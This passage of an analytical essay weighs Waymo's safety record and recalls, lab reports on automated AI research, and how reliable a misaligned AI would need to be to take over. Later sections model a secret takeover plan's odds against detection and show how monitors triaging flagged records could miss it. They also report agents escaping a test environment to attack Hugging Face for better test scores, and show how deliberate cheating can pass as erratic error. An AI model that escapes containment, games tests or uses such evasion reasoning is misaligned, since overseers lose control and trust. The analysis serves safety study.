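| Crashes with injuries, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, over the same distance | 15 | about 404 | 96% fewer |

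Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% rarer. These are the company's own figures for five cities, but small choices in method can't easily explain such large differences. The rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is roughly one for every 200,000 rides, based on about 50 million miles a quarter and half a million rides a week.

This shows that a learning system can be dependable enough to do a hard physical task without a person in control. Google and Waymo needed 17 years from the start of their project in 2009 to reach this scale.

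Waymo's driverless service operates only within set areas. In September 2026 it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five regions (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In each new city, people first drive the cars to map the streets and run tests. At its current pace, Waymo covers less than 0.01% of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

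Waymo employees still help the company's cars remotely. When a car encounters an unclear situation, such as a blocked road, it can send a question to an employee, who suggests a route or describes the situation while the car's software continues to drive. This keeps individual failures harmless if few cars need help at once, but a problem that affects many cars can overload the system. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city, and cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars stopped in the road.

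### School buses and closed lanes

The recalls of late 2026 show that Waymo's cars still had difficulty with school buses after 271 million miles. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. Waymo updated the software on all 2,895 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. It did so because most of the incidents happened after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

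Most of the incidents happened after the update, but that doesn't prove the update did nothing, because the cars have probably driven more miles since then than in all the years before it. Still, a good repair should have left very few incidents.

Construction zones have caused similar trouble. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones. In November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* adds that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One was for cars that entered closed freeway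 lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, after a car following an officer's signals had a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. The cars all run the same software, so they all have the same flaw. For the same reason, a successful repair improves the whole fleet within days, which no campaign to retrain human drivers could do.

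Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed freeway lanes, so they don't appear in its crash statistics. A system can crash far less often than people do and still make mistakes that most people wouldn't, such as driving through a work zone. A company that uses AI agents should likewise expect far fewer serious failures than with human workers, but some mistakes that most workers wouldn't make.

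### Can AI agents avoid the long wait?

People who expect a fast takeover can reply that these systems were all narrow. DEC's engineers had to revise XCON rule by rule, and better driving software doesn't help a doctor choose an antibiotic. A new language model can improve on its predecessor in medicine, programming and planning at the same time, so its makers don't have to spend 17 years on each occupation, as Waymo did on driving.

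There is evidence for this reply, including the experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training on conversation also improved performance in mathematics and code. But improvement across many tasks doesn't bring every task to the same standard. Models still have very different success rates in programming, freelance design work and operating websites. Even in driving, school buses and work zones remained a problem while the overall crash rate was excellent. Someone still has to find out whether a general system is dependable in a particular job, because a better average score doesn't show that.

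Companies can also test software much faster than cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. By contrast, 10,000 copies of a coding agent could finish the 30,000 one-hour tasks in the previous section's test in three hours.

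But car companies had fast tests too. Waymo has driven billions of miles in simulation, and it still needed years on real roads, because a simulator contains only the situations that its designers have recorded or thought of. If they never simulate a power cut, they can't see what happens when one causes hundreds of cars to request help at once.

Fast testing is therefore most useful where the test is nearly the same as the job. A program that runs correctly on a test machine will usually run correctly on a customer's machine, so coding agents can gain experience much faster than self-driving cars did. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or runs a hospital ward would face a problem more like Waymo's. Its developers could simulate the people it deals with, but they would have to wait for real people to respond to learn how they do.

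## How reliable would AI have to be to automate AI research or take over?

AI research can use agents that are far less reliable than a driverless car needs to be, because a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time. Suppose an experiment costs $1,000 and an agent spoils 30% of the ones it runs. If the company can tell which ones are spoiled, a valid result costs about $1,430 on average, which many companies would pay. The final training run of a new model calls for a more reliable agent. If the run costs $100 million, even a 5% chance of ruining it means an expected loss of $5 million.

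Spoiled experiments do more harm when nobody notices them. Suppose agents test 1,000 ideas, of which 50 are good, and mistakes reverse the result of one experiment in ten. The company sees 45 good ideas succeed, but also 95 bad ones, so only about a third of its apparent discoveries are real. Repeating those 140 experiments and keeping only the ideas that succeed again raises the share to 81% if the new mistakes are independent of the old ones, but doesn't help if a copy of the same agent makes the same mistakes again.

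Other research decisions can't be settled by a quick experiment. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks, and that automated researchers can't judge success on tasks they don't yet understand. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics that AI is already good at, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. His comparison is more convincing for research that aims to raise a score than for deciding which abilities to pursue or whether a new model is safe to use.

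### What the laboratories report about their own research

In a September 2026 report, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

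In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs finished models.

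All these figures come from OpenAI. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement.

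If the results are taken at face value, the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. At that pace, agents would reach an 80% success rate on these tasks after another ten months and 99% after about 32 months, in mid-2029. But these tasks take only a few hours, and the fast-takeover forecasts require AI to complete projects that take months or years.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam calculated from OpenAI's data that its agents had an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes. Even on tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. July's results were similar to the average since January, so the horizon looked flat to him, although OpenAI says that success rates generally rose over those months. *AI 2027* had forecast an 80% horizon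 of about 11 hours by July 2026, 44 times as long.

His November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the newer data and finds that the horizon did grow between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. If horizons doubled every four months, a fixed 44-fold gap would delay the fast forecasts by only about 22 months. A widening gap would be much stronger evidence for the slow-diffusion view.

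The 80% horizon is easy to underestimate on real requests, though. If 10% of short requests are impossible because they are ambiguous or a tool is broken, an agent that completes 95% of the others scores only 86%. Naam allowed for such cases in November, and he says that changing the allowance wouldn't alter his overall conclusions much. The gains on long tasks don't contradict him either, because success on tasks of four to eight hours can almost triple while success on 15-minute tasks stays near 80%. A researcher who reviews the results benefits a great deal from the gains on long tasks, but a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs them to become more reliable on short ones.

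Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is level four on a scale from zero (no AI involvement) to five (no human involvement). At level four, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and put none of the work at level five. The 26% is a share of the work, not a success rate, and it doesn't indicate how often the supervisor has to step in.

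### Faster research without dependable agents

AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. She gives it to an agent, spends half an hour checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent has failed:

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 2 h 7 min | 1.4 times |
| 80% | 1 h 6 min | 2.7 times |
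| 99% | 32 min | 5.7 times |
| 100% | 30 min | 6 times |

An agent that fails more often than it succeeds still saves a researcher time if she can recognise its failures. Raising its success rate from 99% to 100% saves her almost nothing more, because she already spends nearly all her time checking. To get more than a sixfold speedup, she must check faster or leave some work unchecked. High reliability becomes essential at that point. *AI 2027* passes it in early 2027, when people need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work.

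The best outside evidence of such a speedup comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people.

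This estimate is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. He uses a model in which

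software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

In this model, a company that wants to double its pace without more computing needs about 3.5 times as much labour, counting work by both people and AI. If it also doubles its research computing, it needs only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing for their experiments, and that allowing for this extra computing reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

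Measures of individual productivity have risen much more than the overall pace of progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive on average. People are poor judges of their own productivity, as METR's programming trial showed. But individual tasks could also speed up far more than twofold while research only doubles in speed, because experiments and decisions still take time.

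People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, Infobae reports that some ideas came from conversations with the company's coding agent, Codex. One researcher said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Others complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced poor work that needed close review before anyone used it on a larger scale. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (his post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

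This isn't wholly reassuring, because research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. With such a speed-up, a company could reach much more capable models while its agents still needed supervision.

### One chance or many

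Some people who expect a fast takeover think little time is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. thezvi also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has said AI could take over within six to 12 months.

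The reliability an AI would need to take over depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose a misaligned AI follows a secret plan with 50 steps, and each step carries a 1% risk of a mistake that exposes the plan and ends it. If the risks are independent, the plan has a 61% chance of success (0.99⁵⁰). That chance falls to 8% if the risk per step is 5%, and rises to 95% if the risk is 0.1%.

An AI that usually fails could still be almost certain to succeed eventually if failure has no consequences and it can keep trying. For example, if each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

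Most real situations lie somewhere between these two, because some failures alert people and others pass unnoticed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole effort, the chance of eventually succeeding is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

This assumes that the AI can keep trying until it either succeeds or someone stops it:

| Chance that a failure ends the effort (d) | 1% success per attempt | 30% success per attempt |
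|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 50% | 2% | 46% |
| 100% | 1% | 30% |

An unreliable AI depends heavily on its failures going unnoticed. If each failed attempt has a 50% chance of leading people to stop the effort, instead of 1%, the weaker system's chance of success drops from 50% to 2%. Better detection also lowers the stronger system's chance, but by much less.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured the success rate per attempt in one setting, a simulated attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be only about half. Attempts on the same network may also not be independent, because an obstacle that the model can't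 overcome would make all of them fail.

The simulated network also had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company had no consequences. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can complete a long attack some of the time, but it provides no estimate of d.

Breaking into one of many poorly defended organisations resembles the case with many chances, since a failed attempt on one doesn't necessarily alert the rest. Taking control of a country, or of the company that runs the AI, is closer to the case with one chance, because people who discovered the plan could shut the system down. A takeover might start with many quiet attempts to gain access and end with a few steps that everyone would notice. The AI would need high reliability mainly for those last steps, unless it had already become too capable for people to stop.

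### Would early failures warn people?

In 2026, AI agents from the leading laboratories broke into outside computer systems even though they weren't dependable in any ordinary sense. In the best-known case that July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* says they did this to get better test scores and that nobody detected the escape at the time. It also lists a break-in at an Australian government website, attempts to break into other government and university sites, and the theft of data from private companies.

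These incidents are strong evidence that AI doesn't have to be reliable to do harm. When hundreds of agents work at once, an attack can succeed even if most of them fail. The incidents are weaker evidence about takeover, which would require the agents to keep control after people noticed them. In these cases people did notice, and OpenAI shut down part of its training system and added restrictions.

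Running many copies gives a misaligned AI more attempts but also more opportunities to expose itself. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If every decision carried the same risk of exposure, that risk could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 billion for the AI to have an even chance of getting through the month undetected. But a misaligned AI could behave normally nearly all the time. If only 50 of those decisions belonged to a secret plan, and each carried a 1% risk of exposure, the AI would have a 61% chance of going undetected, as in the calculation above.

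Someone also has to recognise the warning. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That comes to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in August. Mint reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and that people look at about 50 of the most serious. If one of those 100,000 records contained the only sign of a secret plan, people would find it only if the software ranked it among the 50 or so most serious. If people picked 50 records at random instead, the chance of including that one would be one in 2,000.

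Even a clear warning may not slow AI development much. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In August, it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted work on that model further. The computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by another 59% in a week, but OpenAI reports that it used about 85% of the freed capacity for other models, so total computing use hardly changed.

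Reactions outside the company also varied. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. So early failures did serve as a warning, but many people disagreed about what it meant.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

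### Are failures on long tasks accidents?

A misaligned AI is most dangerous if it pursues the same wrong goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail that way or are just erratic. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the errors are entirely consistent, to 1, when they are entirely inconsistent.

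The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but much more incoherent.

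Larger models didn't solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but seemed to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

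Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If they are right, an AI that needs 50 correct steps in a row is likely to fail. In their tests, averaging several answers reduced variance, but they point out that an agent usually can't average its actions in the real world.

The measure is less informative about goals than its name suggests. In the programming tests, take one automatic check that a model passes in a share p of its attempts. The error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p × (1 − p), so

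error-incoherence = p × (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

For a single check, error-incoherence is the success rate. A model that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that never passes scores 0. The second model may have no wrong goal and just be unable to fix the program.

An agent can also look erratic when its failures serve a purpose. Suppose it does a task honestly in seven runs out of ten and carefully cheats in the other three, which fail the check. Its error-incoherence is 0.7, which makes it look mostly erratic even though all three failures were purposeful. To carry out a covert plan, an agent would need to be consistent within one run, or across copies that work together, and comparing separate runs doesn't measure that.

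Another limit the researchers acknowledge is that they chose tasks where they believed training had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors would come to dominate as models improve. The Hugging Face attack fits this concern better than it fits the idea of an accident, because hundreds of agents worked together towards better test scores. The models in the study were also much weaker than those involved in the 2026 incidents.

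### Do accidents slow AI down?

People who expect slow diffusion think erratic failures will delay adoption, because companies respond to them with more checks, tighter permissions and later releases. In his July 2026 talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan again said that recursive self-improvement could overturn his and Kapoor's framework, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

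The events of 2026 partly support the expectation of delay. OpenAI paused training because of the incidents, and it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. But the delays were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
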